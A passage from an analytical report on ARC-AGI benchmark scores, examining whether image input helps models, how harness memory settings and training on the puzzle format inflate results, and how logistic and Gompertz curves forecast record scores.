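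The signal would have been misleading for test-time training, which produced the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 contests. Chollet and colleagues expected it or something similar to become popular from 2026, but ARC Prize's accounts of o3 and GPT-6 Astra don't mention either model updating its weights during the test.

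## Whether image input helps models solve ARC tasks

Patel suggested in 2024 that models trained on images would be much better at ARC's spatial puzzles. Multimodal models have since gone from failing ARC-AGI to largely solving it, but this doesn't show that image input was the reason, because ARC Prize sent the grids as text for most of the official scores.

### How a grid reaches a model

As text, a grid is a list of numbers, written row by row, in which each number stands for a colour. Horizontal neighbours stay next to each other in the list, but a cell and the one below it are a full row apart. In the bar puzzle described earlier, a horizontal bar of five blue cells would be the same number five times in succession. If the bar were vertical in a grid 20 columns wide, 19 other numbers would separate each blue cell from the next, and the model would have to infer that the five cells form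 one object.

The way a puzzle was presented as text mattered for older models. *Multimodal Reasoning to Solve the ARC-AGI Challenge* reports that Xu and colleagues found GPT-4 did better on text puzzles in which objects move horizontally than on similar ones with vertical movement. Its accuracy roughly doubled when it was given a description of the objects and their coordinates. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) compared nine text formats before settling on comma-separated values.

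A multimodal model typically cuts a picture into small squares called patches and turns them into image tokens, which it processes along with the words. A picture of a grid keeps vertical neighbours together and takes far fewer tokens than text. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 64-by-64 grid from ARC-AGI-3 takes about 4,000 tokens as text and about 308 as a picture. But each image token then covers about 13 cells on average, so the model can easily lose track of which cell has which colour.

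*Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 copied out pictures of 15-by-15 grids of filled and empty cells. The models got 84% to 91% of cells right when the pictures showed the cells as text characters, but only 60% to 73% when they showed black and white squares. Leaving every cell empty would have scored between 58% and 89%, depending on the grid, so the models could barely read the squares. In ARC, one wrong cell fails the task. Even a model that reads 99% of cells correctly would copy all 225 correctly only about 10% of the time, if its errors are independent.

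A system can also use both images and text. Greenblatt's 2024 program search gave GPT-4o each grid as an image and in several text versions, according to *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. Tufa Labs' system, which won the mid-contest prize for ARC-AGI-3, has a picture, the text grid and a tool for zooming in on regions. ARC Prize reports that the system switches between them as needed.

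### What the official tests send

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* describes the tasks in their native form as lists of integers, which software can also display as coloured grids. In ARC Prize's tests, models receive the integers and must answer in integers.

The official ARC-AGI-3 software, called the Standard harness, also sends text, according to Han and colleagues. After each move, the model gets up to seven grids of numbers, because some moves set off a short animation. It replies with the name of a move or the row and column of a cell to click. The Provider Adapter harness probably sends text too, since ARC Prize mentions no images in describing it.

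### Puzzles as text and as pictures

In early comparisons, models did better with text than with images. *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reports that the version of GPT-4 that could see pictures did substantially worse than the text-only version on ConceptARC, a set of simpler ARC-style puzzles, each built around one idea such as "inside and outside".

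Reasoning models had the same problem two years later. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on all 480 ConceptARC tasks in both forms, with one attempt per task. People, who saw pictures, got 73% right.

| Model | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
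| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |

The models often misjudged the size of the grid in the picture. Python helped o3 because the model could use it to run image-processing software and measure the grid.

The models understood more of the image tasks than their scores show. Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state each rule in words and checked the answers by hand. With images and Python, o3 gave the intended rule on 40.0% of tasks but the correct grid on only 29.2%. For Gemini the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models had to answer in numbers in both conditions, so only the image condition required them to translate colours into numbers.

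Models are also more familiar with ARC puzzles as text. When Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "#", GPT-5.2's average score on the public tasks fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles were otherwise unchanged, so some of the gap between text and images probably comes from training on ARC puzzles in their usual format.

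*Think Visually, Reason Textually* (Zhang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) found that images help models find the rule in a task but hurt their ability to apply it. The study split each of the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1 into these two steps and switched the grids from text to images in one step at a time. o4-mini scored 42.5% when it used text for both steps, 45.5% when it found the rule from images and applied it in text, and 25.0% when it used images for both. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the same pattern.

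One example suggests why. GPT-4o described the rule as selecting the most common number when given the task as text, but correctly identified it as keeping the large connected blocks of colour when given a picture. Pictures make shapes easy to see, but the answer has to be exact in every cell.

Finding the rule visually raised scores by about 3 points in all three models. That is only 12 tasks out of 400, so the gain could be partly luck, although its similarity across models makes this less likely. Zhang and colleagues got a bit more by also turning the finished answer into a picture and having the model check it against the examples. Using pictures for both steps raised scores by 2 to 7 points over plain text, depending on the model. This gain is useful but tiny compared with the rise in official scores since 2024.

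### Solving ARC without language

The best case for treating ARC as a visual test comes from VARC, one of the small networks in the earlier comparison of test-time training. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!*, Hu, Cy and colleagues (2025) built it from a standard image-recognition design with 18 million parameters. It processes no language and was trained only on ARC puzzles.

VARC places each grid at a random position and size on a 64×64-pixel canvas, cuts the canvas into 2×2-pixel patches, and predicts the colour of every pixel in the output. For each new task, it trains for about 70 seconds at test time, then chooses its answer by a vote among its predictions for 510 differently placed copies of the test grid.

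VARC, the vision model introduced in "ARC Is a Vision Problem!", scored 54.5% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, about 10 points more than the Tiny Recursive Model. Combined with a second vision network, it scored 60.4%, about the same as the average person in one study. Design choices borrowed from computer vision, such as encoding positions in two dimensions and varying the size of the grid, together added 27.7 points.

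A network can learn many ARC-AGI-1 rules from spatial structure alone, and building that structure in helps a lot when the network is small and trained from scratch. But on ARC-AGI-2, VARC scored only 8.3%, or 11.1% in combination. Training only on ARC-AGI-1 puzzles may have held it back, but frontier models that read the puzzles as text already scored higher. Large models may have learned to handle rows and columns from their much broader training, in which case they would gain less from the same design.

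### The dispute over perception

Some researchers think models fail ARC-style tasks mainly because they misperceive the grid. In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o describe each picture in words and then solve the puzzle with those descriptions added. GPT-4o saw each picture separately when describing it, so the descriptions couldn't include hints about the rule. Its score on Mini-ARC, a set of smaller ARC-style puzzles, rose from 8% to 20%.

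On a different test, about which objects make a board light up, the older model LLaVA-1.5 scored 22% by itself, 34.5% with its own descriptions, and 82.5% with descriptions by GPT-4o. Its main problem was clearly poor vision.

Wang and colleagues also reviewed the models' failures and attributed about 80% of them to perception. This figure probably overstates the problem, because they assigned each failure to the first step that went wrong, and perception comes first. If a model misread a grid but would have missed the rule anyway, they still counted that as a perception failure. On Mini-ARC, reasoning errors rose from 5 of 44 failures to 13 of 37 once GPT-4o had the descriptions, and it still failed about 80% of the puzzles.

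The larger difficulty is that the experiments used images, whereas official ARC scores come from text. The experiments show that GPT-4o and LLaVA-1.5 perceived images poorly, which agrees with Beger and colleagues' results, but this can't explain low official scores.

By contrast, *ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's paper on the benchmark of the same name, says that perception and the format of the grids "are not limiting factors", citing Opus 4.6's success on one game with a hand-built harness. But images might still have made the grids easier to read. ARC Prize's later review of replays is better evidence for its view, because models often correctly described what a move did but failed to turn it into a rule.

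Banwait (2026) argues in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* that perception does govern ARC-AGI-3 scores. On the first level of the game ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to win in 200 to 300 moves when given text, but won in 12 to 24 when given an image. The difference is large, but it comes from a single trial on one tutorial level. On a harder level, the model failed with screenshots alone and won in six moves once Banwait also told it what the objects were and how the game worked. That result doesn't isolate the effect of perception, because working out how the game works is most of the challenge.

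Banwait's system, which converts each grid into a list of objects and spatial relations, scored 16.53% on the hidden contest games. Tufa Labs' June entry scored 1.21%, but it used a different model, so the gap can't be attributed to perception alone. On the public games, adding the written description of spatial relations raised the system's efficiency score only from 59.4% to 63.5%.

The most informative experiment uses VISTA, a harness by Han and colleagues that shows the model pictures and lets it look back at any earlier frame. They built the harness up in stages, running GPT-5.6 Sol on the 25 public games.

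| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness, with text grids | 13.3% |
| Pictures instead of text | 47.3% |
| Higher limits on moves and time | 51.7% |
| One continuous conversation, condensed when too long | 65.8% |
| Notes that the model keeps | 70.1% |
| Tool for looking back at earlier frames | 94.1% |
| Tool for reading exact pixel colours | 99.0% |

The second row is weak evidence that images help, because Han and colleagues took the 13.3% from published results and ran the other setups through different software. They treat that figure only as an outside reference. When they used text grids in the finished harness, the score stayed about the same, but the model needed slightly more moves and more than twice as many tokens (71.9 million per game, against 30.7 million with images).

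If GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't understand text grids, it should have done much worse in that last test. The early gain more likely came from pictures taking up less space, as Han and colleagues also suggest. The official harness keeps 175,000 tokens of history and discards the oldest turns. A seven-frame animation takes about 28,000 tokens as text and 2,200 as pictures, so the history can hold about six such moves as text and nearly 80 as pictures. In July, OpenAI almost tripled the same 13.3% by changing what the model could retain.

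Other teams' systems that read text and write programs also scored 99% to 100% on the public games, so a top score doesn't require images. (All these games were public before the models came out, so the models may have trained on them.) ARC Prize seems mostly right about frontier models in 2026, although the format can still matter a lot when a harness has little memory.

VISTA also shows that image input has become much better, or at least that it suits games much better than puzzles. In 2025, o3 scored about 70 points lower on ConceptARC with pictures than with text. A year later, GPT-5.6 Sol did equally well with either in VISTA. Part of the reason may be that a move in a game takes only a key press or a click, whereas a puzzle requires an entire error-free grid.

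### How much of the rise to credit to images

Multimodal models have improved enormously on ARC-AGI since 2024, but there is little evidence that being multimodal is the reason. Image input contributed nothing directly to the official scores on ARC-AGI-1 and 2, or on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness, because the models received no images.

Training on images could still have helped indirectly, by giving models a better sense of space that they apply to text. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (2026) tests this by comparing four multimodal models with their text-only counterparts on grids written as text. The multimodal models did better on some tasks and worse on others, with no clear overall advantage. These were open models much weaker than frontier models, so larger models might still benefit.

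Hu and colleagues list ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard scores of 5% for GPT-4o, which is multimodal but answers directly, and 15.8% for DeepSeek R1, which takes only text but reasons at length. The two models differ in many other ways, but the gap fits the earlier evidence that reasoning drove the gains.

Image input is more likely to have contributed to some of the progress outside the official leaderboard, where developers choose the input format. Tufa Labs credited images with part of its gains, and VISTA used them to cut costs. But better vision in the next model is a weak reason to expect a jump in official scores unless ARC Prize starts sending tasks as images.

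## How test software and training on the format change scores

A new model may score higher on ARC-AGI than the last one because the tester changed the test software or the developer trained the model on similar puzzles. A forecaster who mistakes either gain for general ability will expect it to carry over to the next version of the benchmark, and it may not.

### What a model remembers between moves

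In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the model replies once per move, and the harness controls what information carries over to the next move. *ARC-AGI-3* reproduces the launch prompt, which includes the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn." The Standard harness keeps this visible reply but deletes the hidden reasoning that came before it, where recent models do much of their thinking.

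The Standard harness keeps a model's replies from one move to the next but not its private reasoning, so it partly tests whether the model writes down what it will need later. For example, a model might work out privately on move 12 that a door opens only for a player carrying a blue tile, but reply only "left". On move 13, it has a record of the move but not of the reasoning behind it, so it has to work out the rule again and may settle on a different one. It would still have the rule if it had included it in its reply.

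Long games cause a second problem, because the official harness discards the oldest turns when the history gets too long. OpenAI gives the limit as 175,000 characters, which is enough for about 42 moves, or fewer if moves set off animations. A person needs about 50 moves for level 6 of the public game vc33 alone. By the end of such a level, a model can no longer see how the level began, and it loses any notes in the dropped messages unless it has repeated them.

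The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that each company built for its own model. For GPT-6 Astra, it passes the hidden reasoning on to the next move in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it condenses the history (OpenAI calls this compaction) instead of cutting off the beginning. OpenAI trains its models with both features and uses both in ChatGPT, so the Standard harness also tests the models under conditions they weren't trained for.

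### OpenAI's two settings

In OpenAI's July 2026 test on the 25 public games, retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to about a sixth. The model spent less time thinking before each move because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch. OpenAI reported only the combined gain, so it's unclear how much each setting contributed.

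OpenAI had an obvious interest in the result, which it published five days after Claude Opus 5 took the record. But the explanation is plausible, and the later Astra results support it.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, which was scored on the semi-private games. The two models played different games with different software, so the comparison doesn't show which is better.

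Chollet accepted most of OpenAI's point. In a reply quoted by The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general-purpose settings that a company hadn't developed for ARC-AGI-3 and that any customer can use. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

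### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

In September, ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
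| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The scores span 45 points with the Standard harness and about 3 with the Provider Adapter harness, which is less than two games out of 55. The Provider Adapter runs also cost 34% to 60% less at the same effort. On the public and semi-private games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs used about half as many tokens.

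The most surprising result is in the bottom row, where the Provider Adapter harness raised the score from 35.2% to 96.7% with reasoning switched off. There should be no hidden reasoning to preserve at that setting, so the gain probably comes from how the harness handles a long history.

Oddly, Astra also did worse at low effort than with no reasoning on the Standard harness. One possible explanation is that a model without hidden reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while a model at low effort does a little thinking in private, which is then lost. This is a guess, but it would also explain why Astra did slightly better at low effort than with no reasoning on the Provider Adapter harness.

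The harness can change which company appears to be ahead. In the December results with the Standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 led GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points and Gemini 4 Argon by 31. On ARC Prize's results list, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 is first with 100%, and Fable 5.2 leads Argon by only 0.2 points, 97.7% to 97.5%. The list doesn't name the harness, but these scores presumably come from the Provider Adapter.

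Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that The Next Web made this mistake in its own launch coverage. It also reports that OpenAI's announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% in a draft for journalists and 99.99% in the live version. The draft figure matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort, and the live figure is close to its result at high effort. Choosing the best of six settings matters little when their scores differ by 3 points, but it would matter a lot with the Standard harness.

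### Harnesses built for the games

Memory settings are general features, but people can also build a harness specifically for ARC-AGI-3. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers hadn't seen. The Duke University harness mentioned earlier came from this work. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87, but the model still scored 0% on bp35.

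The test shows that a harness can make an enormous difference on some games and none on others. *ARC-AGI-3* goes further and treats the result as clear evidence that such harnesses work on games their designers have seen and fail on others. But tr87 isn't one of the three games the researchers worked from. If they really hadn't seen it, the harness carried over to one unfamiliar game and failed on another.

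The Duke team later tested a simpler design more thoroughly. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a coding agent a log of every screen, move and result, which the agent can search by writing code. The instructions are only about 30 lines long. On the public games, with at most 500 moves per game, the log raised scores by an average of 18 points across GPT-5.5, Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.5 went from 24.0% to 41.2%.

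The gain depended on the model being able to analyse the log with code. GPT-5.5 scored 23.1% when it could only read files, 27.2% when it could also search them for text, and 38.3% when it could run Python. Adding tools for writing and editing files, which a model needs to keep notes, raised the score to 41.2%. Erasing everything except the log after each call barely changed the score.

A full log helped most in games where the current screen doesn't reveal the rules. In m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the full log and averaged 34.2% without it. In sb26 and cd82, where the screen shows most of what matters, GPT-5.5 did well with or without it.

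Fox and colleagues also tried the design on NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent. They gave GPT-5.6 five attempts at the same dungeon and kept the log between attempts. Its best progress score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without. This is good evidence that a harness can be general, because NetHack was not designed to resemble ARC-AGI-3.

Other developers have reported even higher scores on the public games. The table shows a selection of these self-reported scores from ARC Prize's community leaderboard. The systems use different models.

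| System | Approach | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | Can have a helper build and test a model of the game | 100% | $2,986 |
| Retrodict | Checks each theory against all earlier screens before moving | 99.9% | $654 |
| baseline1 | Builds a Python model of the game and plans with it | 99.0% | $400 |
| DreamTeam | Six agents share files and a model of the game | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| OpenClaw | General agent software that ARC Prize adapted | 5.2% | $2,912 |

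Spending more on a more elaborate harness doesn't guarantee a better score. The limits on a run also affect its score. When Fox and colleagues rescored a GPT-5.5 run of baseline1 with a limit of 500 moves per game, the run scored 45.1%. The 99.0% in the table may reflect a better model, a looser limit or both.

A perfect score on the public games is weak evidence of ability. ARC Prize released a harness that wins all of them by replaying human moves, to explain why its official leaderboard never uses public scores.

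Companies that sell or promote agent software tend not to mention that scores also depend on which games are used. NVIDIA advertises a system that raised Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* compares its 99.95% with Opus 5's official 30.16%. The official figure comes from the semi-private games, which outsiders can't download, so both comparisons almost certainly reflect different games as well as different software.

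### Training on ARC puzzles

The clearest case of training on the format is the o3 preview of December 2024, which was trained on about 300 of the 400 public training tasks. Chollet mentioned this training when he announced the score (quoted in Willison 2024). The training was deliberate but within the rules, because ARC Prize publishes those tasks to teach the format and the basic ideas behind it, and it measured o3's score on different, hidden tasks.

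The training still makes the score harder to interpret. ARC Prize had no version of the preview trained without the ARC tasks to compare it with, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many of its 75.7 points depended on them. Comparing it with the o3 released to customers in April 2025, which scored lower, doesn't help either, because that was a different model that used less computing power for each answer.

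A year later, ARC Prize found signs that models had learned from ARC data, though no one had announced it. ARC Prize's test prompt contains only grids of numbers and doesn't mention ARC or colours. But in its reasoning on one task, Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Target is Green (3)" and called 6 magenta. ARC's display software uses the same colours for those numbers, and the matching is arbitrary, so the model must have learned it from material about ARC.

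Chollet and colleagues conclude that models were overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, "accidentally or intentionally", but couldn't measure how much this helped. The colour code is strong evidence of exposure but almost no evidence of intent, because a model trained on the web would pick it up from years of papers, code and forum posts about ARC. Knowing that 3 means green doesn't solve a puzzle, so the 14 points that GPT-5.2 lost on ARC-AGI-1 when Beger and colleagues replaced the digits with symbols are a better guide to the size of the effect.

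Hidden tasks don't fully protect against this kind of training. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could get around them. A model generates new puzzles in the ARC style and tries to solve them, software checks the answers, and the developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, so a hidden task may be very close to one the model has trained on, even if its details are new. The 60-benchmark study described earlier also found no clear benefit from private test sets, although it included only four.

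ARC Prize changed the design of ARC-AGI-3 in response. ARC-AGI-2 has about ten public tasks for every private one, whereas ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 hidden ones. The hidden games also use mostly different mechanics from the public ones. This makes it harder to learn the hidden games from the public ones, but a developer can still train a model on a wide range of invented puzzle games.

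### The Witness comparison

Opus 5 raised this suspicion in July 2026, when it scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 1.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning tested both models on Witness, his own private benchmark of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Opus 5's gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

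In one game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thought this pattern fitted a model trained on data from the genre, but he said Witness couldn't identify what data Anthropic had used.

Greg Kamradt, president of the ARC Prize Foundation, replied that the results didn't rule out a broader improvement in reasoning. A puzzle made of familiar mechanics may not test novelty, and one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 had beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring far lower overall. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 improved on Witness overall, but by much less.

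Part of the difference may come from scoring. ARC-AGI-3's rules can turn a moderate improvement into a very large gain in score, and a benchmark with gentler scoring would show a smaller gain. Scoring probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because under the simple model of game levels used earlier, Opus 5's chance of passing each level was still 74%, against 20% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, so it could have collected similar games and rewarded the model for exploring and planning in them. That doesn't prove it targeted the benchmark, and Anthropic hasn't explained the gain. Witness makes it more likely that some of the improvement was specific to this kind of game, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic deliberately tried to raise the ARC score or whether general training on games happened to help.

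### The case for real generalisation

There is good reason to think the ARC-AGI-3 gains are mostly real. Models earned their official scores on games that have never been public, though ARC Prize acknowledges possible leaks. The designers also checked that the games differed from each other. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

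Astra played more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which supports the same conclusion. A system that tried things at random, or searched blindly for a winning sequence, would use far more moves. However, a model that had practiced a lot on similar games would also play efficiently, so this result is better evidence against brute force than against training on the format.

Comparing the public and semi-private scores is one way to check for memorisation, because models can train on the public games. With the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5 points higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones. This would be suspicious if the public games were harder, but, as noted earlier, ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of whether they are. The public set has only 25 games, so the difference could also be due to chance, and it's far too small to suggest that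 the model had simply memorised solutions.

Success on unrelated games is more persuasive. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game released after the model's training cutoff. The training data may have covered the first game in the series, but it can't have included that challenge.

Migdał and Grabowski, in *Kimi K3 is Open, Opus 5 is Good*, tested Opus 5 and other models on the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. The game is seven years old, but they saw no sign in the replays that the models knew the solutions. *Claude Opus 5 just beat my text-based adventure game* reports that Opus 5 was the first model to finish a ten-room text adventure that a blogger had written as a personal test. This is a single anecdote, and the blogger used a custom harness.

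The evidence suggests that models have become much better at working out the rules of small games they have never seen, and that this skill extends beyond ARC-AGI-3, though some of it may be specific to games. ARC Prize describes Astra as real progress towards generalisation but not as artificial general intelligence, partly because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of the real world.

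A test that nobody can prepare for would help settle the matter. Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles* consists of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, and Epoch AI keeps both the questions and the game secret. A developer could still train on many board games, but couldn't train specifically for this one.

### What a forecast has to specify

A forecast about an ARC-AGI score has to specify the task set, the harness and the cost limit. For example, someone might have asked in August 2026 whether a model would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of September. Astra's twelve runs support either answer, because the model reached 85% at every effort level with the Provider Adapter harness and at none with the Standard harness. If the question had applied the $10,000 limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, none of the runs would have counted, since the cheapest cost $17,332. ARC Prize states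 the same limit in the notes to its leaderboard, so "the top score on the leaderboard" isn't precise enough either.

The number of attempts also affects scores. In the Duke tests, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over single runs and scored 60.1% on the best of five runs for each game. ARC Prize uses a single run, while some harness developers report the better of two.

Unfinished runs can be just as misleading. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 with ARC-AGI* reports that OpenAI's o4-mini at high effort scored 89% on ARC-AGI-1, but only on the 29 of 100 tasks for which it returned answers. ARC Prize warned readers not to treat this as the model's score. Counting the missing answers as wrong, as its leaderboard does, would give about 26%.

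A forecaster could avoid these problems by asking, "Will ARC Prize publish a score of at least 85% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 by 30 June 2027, from a single run that uses the Standard harness and costs less than $50,000?"

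## Forecasting from score curves and from general capability

Once a forecaster has chosen a task set, a harness and a date, the easiest method is to extend the trend in the benchmark's past scores. The other common statistical method is to forecast models' general capability, then estimate the score a model that capable should get. Neither method would have been much use for ARC-AGI-3 in April 2026, but by July a simple curve through the record scores gave a roughly correct forecast for September.

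### Turning an S-curve into a straight line

Scores can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a straight line through them sooner or later predicts something impossible. Forecasters therefore usually fit an S-shaped logistic curve:

s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here s(t) is the record score at time t, and L is the ceiling, the highest score that models can ever reach. The midpoint t₀ is the date on which the record reaches half the ceiling. The slope k sets how quickly the record rises. Rearranging the formula gives

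ln(s / (L − s)) = k(t − t₀)

With a ceiling of 100%, the left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. If the score follows a logistic curve over time, its log-odds therefore follow a straight line, and two dated scores are enough to draw it.

A record score that starts at 1% and gains one unit of log-odds every month rises to about 3%, 7%, 17%, 36%, 60%, 80% and 92% over seven months. On a chart of percentage scores, the middle months look like a breakthrough even though the monthly gain in log-odds is constant. A forecaster who extends this trend assumes that gain will stay the same, but it may not.

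### ARC-AGI-3 as a test case

The ARC-AGI-3 scores allow a fair test of extrapolation, because GPT-6 Astra's results of 3 September 2026 followed several scores on the same harness. Each row of the table gives a forecast for that date, capped at 100%, made by extending a line through two record scores.

| Earlier score | Later score | Log-odds gained per month | Forecast for 3 September |
|---|---|---|---|
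| 0.37% (25 March) | 0.43% (23 April) | 0.2 | 0.9% |
| 0.43% (23 April) | 1.5% (28 May) | 1.1 | 34% |
| 0.43% (23 April) | 7.8% (9 July) | 1.2 | 42% |
| 0.43% (23 April) | 30.2% (24 July) | 1.5 | 77% |

The 42% comes from extrapolating the log-odds of the record score, which rose from −5.44 (a score of 0.43%) to −2.47 (7.8%) in 77 days. That is a gain of 2.97, or 0.0386 a day. Another 56 days at that pace would add 2.16 and bring the log-odds to −0.31, which corresponds to a score of 42%.

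Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness. The line to 7.8% was 21 points too low and the line to 30.2% was 14 points too high, which is decent for a method that needs only two numbers and simple arithmetic. The April line was useless, but it would have looked reasonable at the time because its pace of 1.9 units a year is close to the pace at which scores rose on SWE-bench Verified and Humanity's Last Exam.

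The April line failed because its slope reflected noise. Winning one tutorial level at the human baseline, in one six-level game out of 55, adds about 0.09 percentage points to the benchmark score, which is more than the difference between 0.37% and 0.43%. One more tutorial level would have raised the September forecast to about 2%, and one fewer would have made the line slope downwards.

Opus 4.8's score of 1.5% was a much better signal. Its gain over GPT-5.5 was equivalent to about twelve tutorial levels, so it was unlikely to be luck. On an ordinary chart, the record would still have looked flat near zero, but in log-odds it was already rising by more than one unit a month. A score curve becomes useful once the rise has begun, which in this case was by the end of May, when the record was still below 2%.

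That conclusion is easier to reach in hindsight. In June, only one score was clearly above the noise, and a forecaster would have had to trust it enough to predict a twentyfold rise by September.

The forecasts also depend on which dates are used. The table uses the release date for each model that came out after launch, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) mentions that some customers had Sol in a limited preview before 9 July. ARC Prize published its GPT-5.5 analysis on 1 May, eight days after the model's release. Starting from 1 May instead raises the 42% forecast to 49% and the 77% forecast to 80%.

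The choice of models matters more. A line through GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, which came out only 15 days apart, predicts 97%. A line from GPT-5.5 to Fable 5, which came out on 9 June and scored about 20%, predicts over 99%. But ARC Prize hadn't yet tested Fable 5 when Sol came out.

Using every record is safer and also allows an estimate of the uncertainty. An ordinary least-squares line through the five scores from 0.37% to 30.2% predicts 52% for 3 September, which is closer to 62.7% than either July line. The scores scatter widely around the line, so the 90% prediction interval runs from 10% to 91%, and giving only the central figure would overstate the forecast's precision.

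None of these lines could have forecast Astra's 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, because the tester started a new series with that harness and a curve can only extend an existing one.

### How the ceiling and the shape move the date

Forecasters often want the date on which a record will cross a threshold, rather than the score on a given date. This depends heavily on assumptions that early scores can't check. The next table takes the line from 0.43% to 30.2% and varies the ceiling. Its last row uses a different S-curve, the Gompertz curve, which approaches its ceiling more slowly than it leaves the floor:

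s(t) = L · exp(−e^(−c(t − t₁)))

In this formula c sets the speed, and t₁ is the date on which the record reaches 37% of the ceiling.

| Curve | Forecast for 3 September | Date of reaching 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, ceiling 100% | 77% | 13 September |
| Logistic, ceiling 90% | 72% | 1 October |
| Logistic, ceiling 86% | 70% | 31 October |
| Logistic, ceiling 80% | 67% | never |
| Gompertz, ceiling 100% | 54% | 22 November |

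All five curves pass exactly through both scores, so a forecaster in July could not have chosen between them from those scores alone. The logistic forecasts for early September differ by only 10 points, but the dates for reaching 85% range from mid-September to never. A logistic curve flattens as it nears its ceiling, so a small change in the ceiling can delay the date by weeks or months.

A ceiling near 100% was a reasonable assumption for ARC-AGI-3, but the ceiling is unknown for many other benchmarks. Even an audit can underestimate it, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

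The later ARC-AGI-3 results favour the Gompertz curve. For 4 December, the logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% predicted a record of 99.7%, and the Gompertz curve predicted 87%. The best score with the Standard harness by then was 81.2%. Between September and December the record gained about 0.3 units of log-odds a month, a fifth of its earlier pace. In July, Alberto wrote that extending the line on the chart would saturate ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. The line from 0.43% to 7.8% supports this, since it reaches 85% in late October. Alberto's forecast was right with the Provider Adapter harness, but with the Standard harness the record was still below 85% in early December.

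One benchmark is too little evidence to prefer the Gompertz curve in general. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the record scores on each major benchmark from 2020 to 2025, then picks among them with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Its logistic and Gompertz curves each have four parameters, including the ceiling. This method works for a benchmark with a long history, but ARC-AGI-3 had only five record scores before September. A four-parameter curve could have fit nearly all of them and still have predicted almost anything.

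### Forecasts from training compute and from other benchmarks

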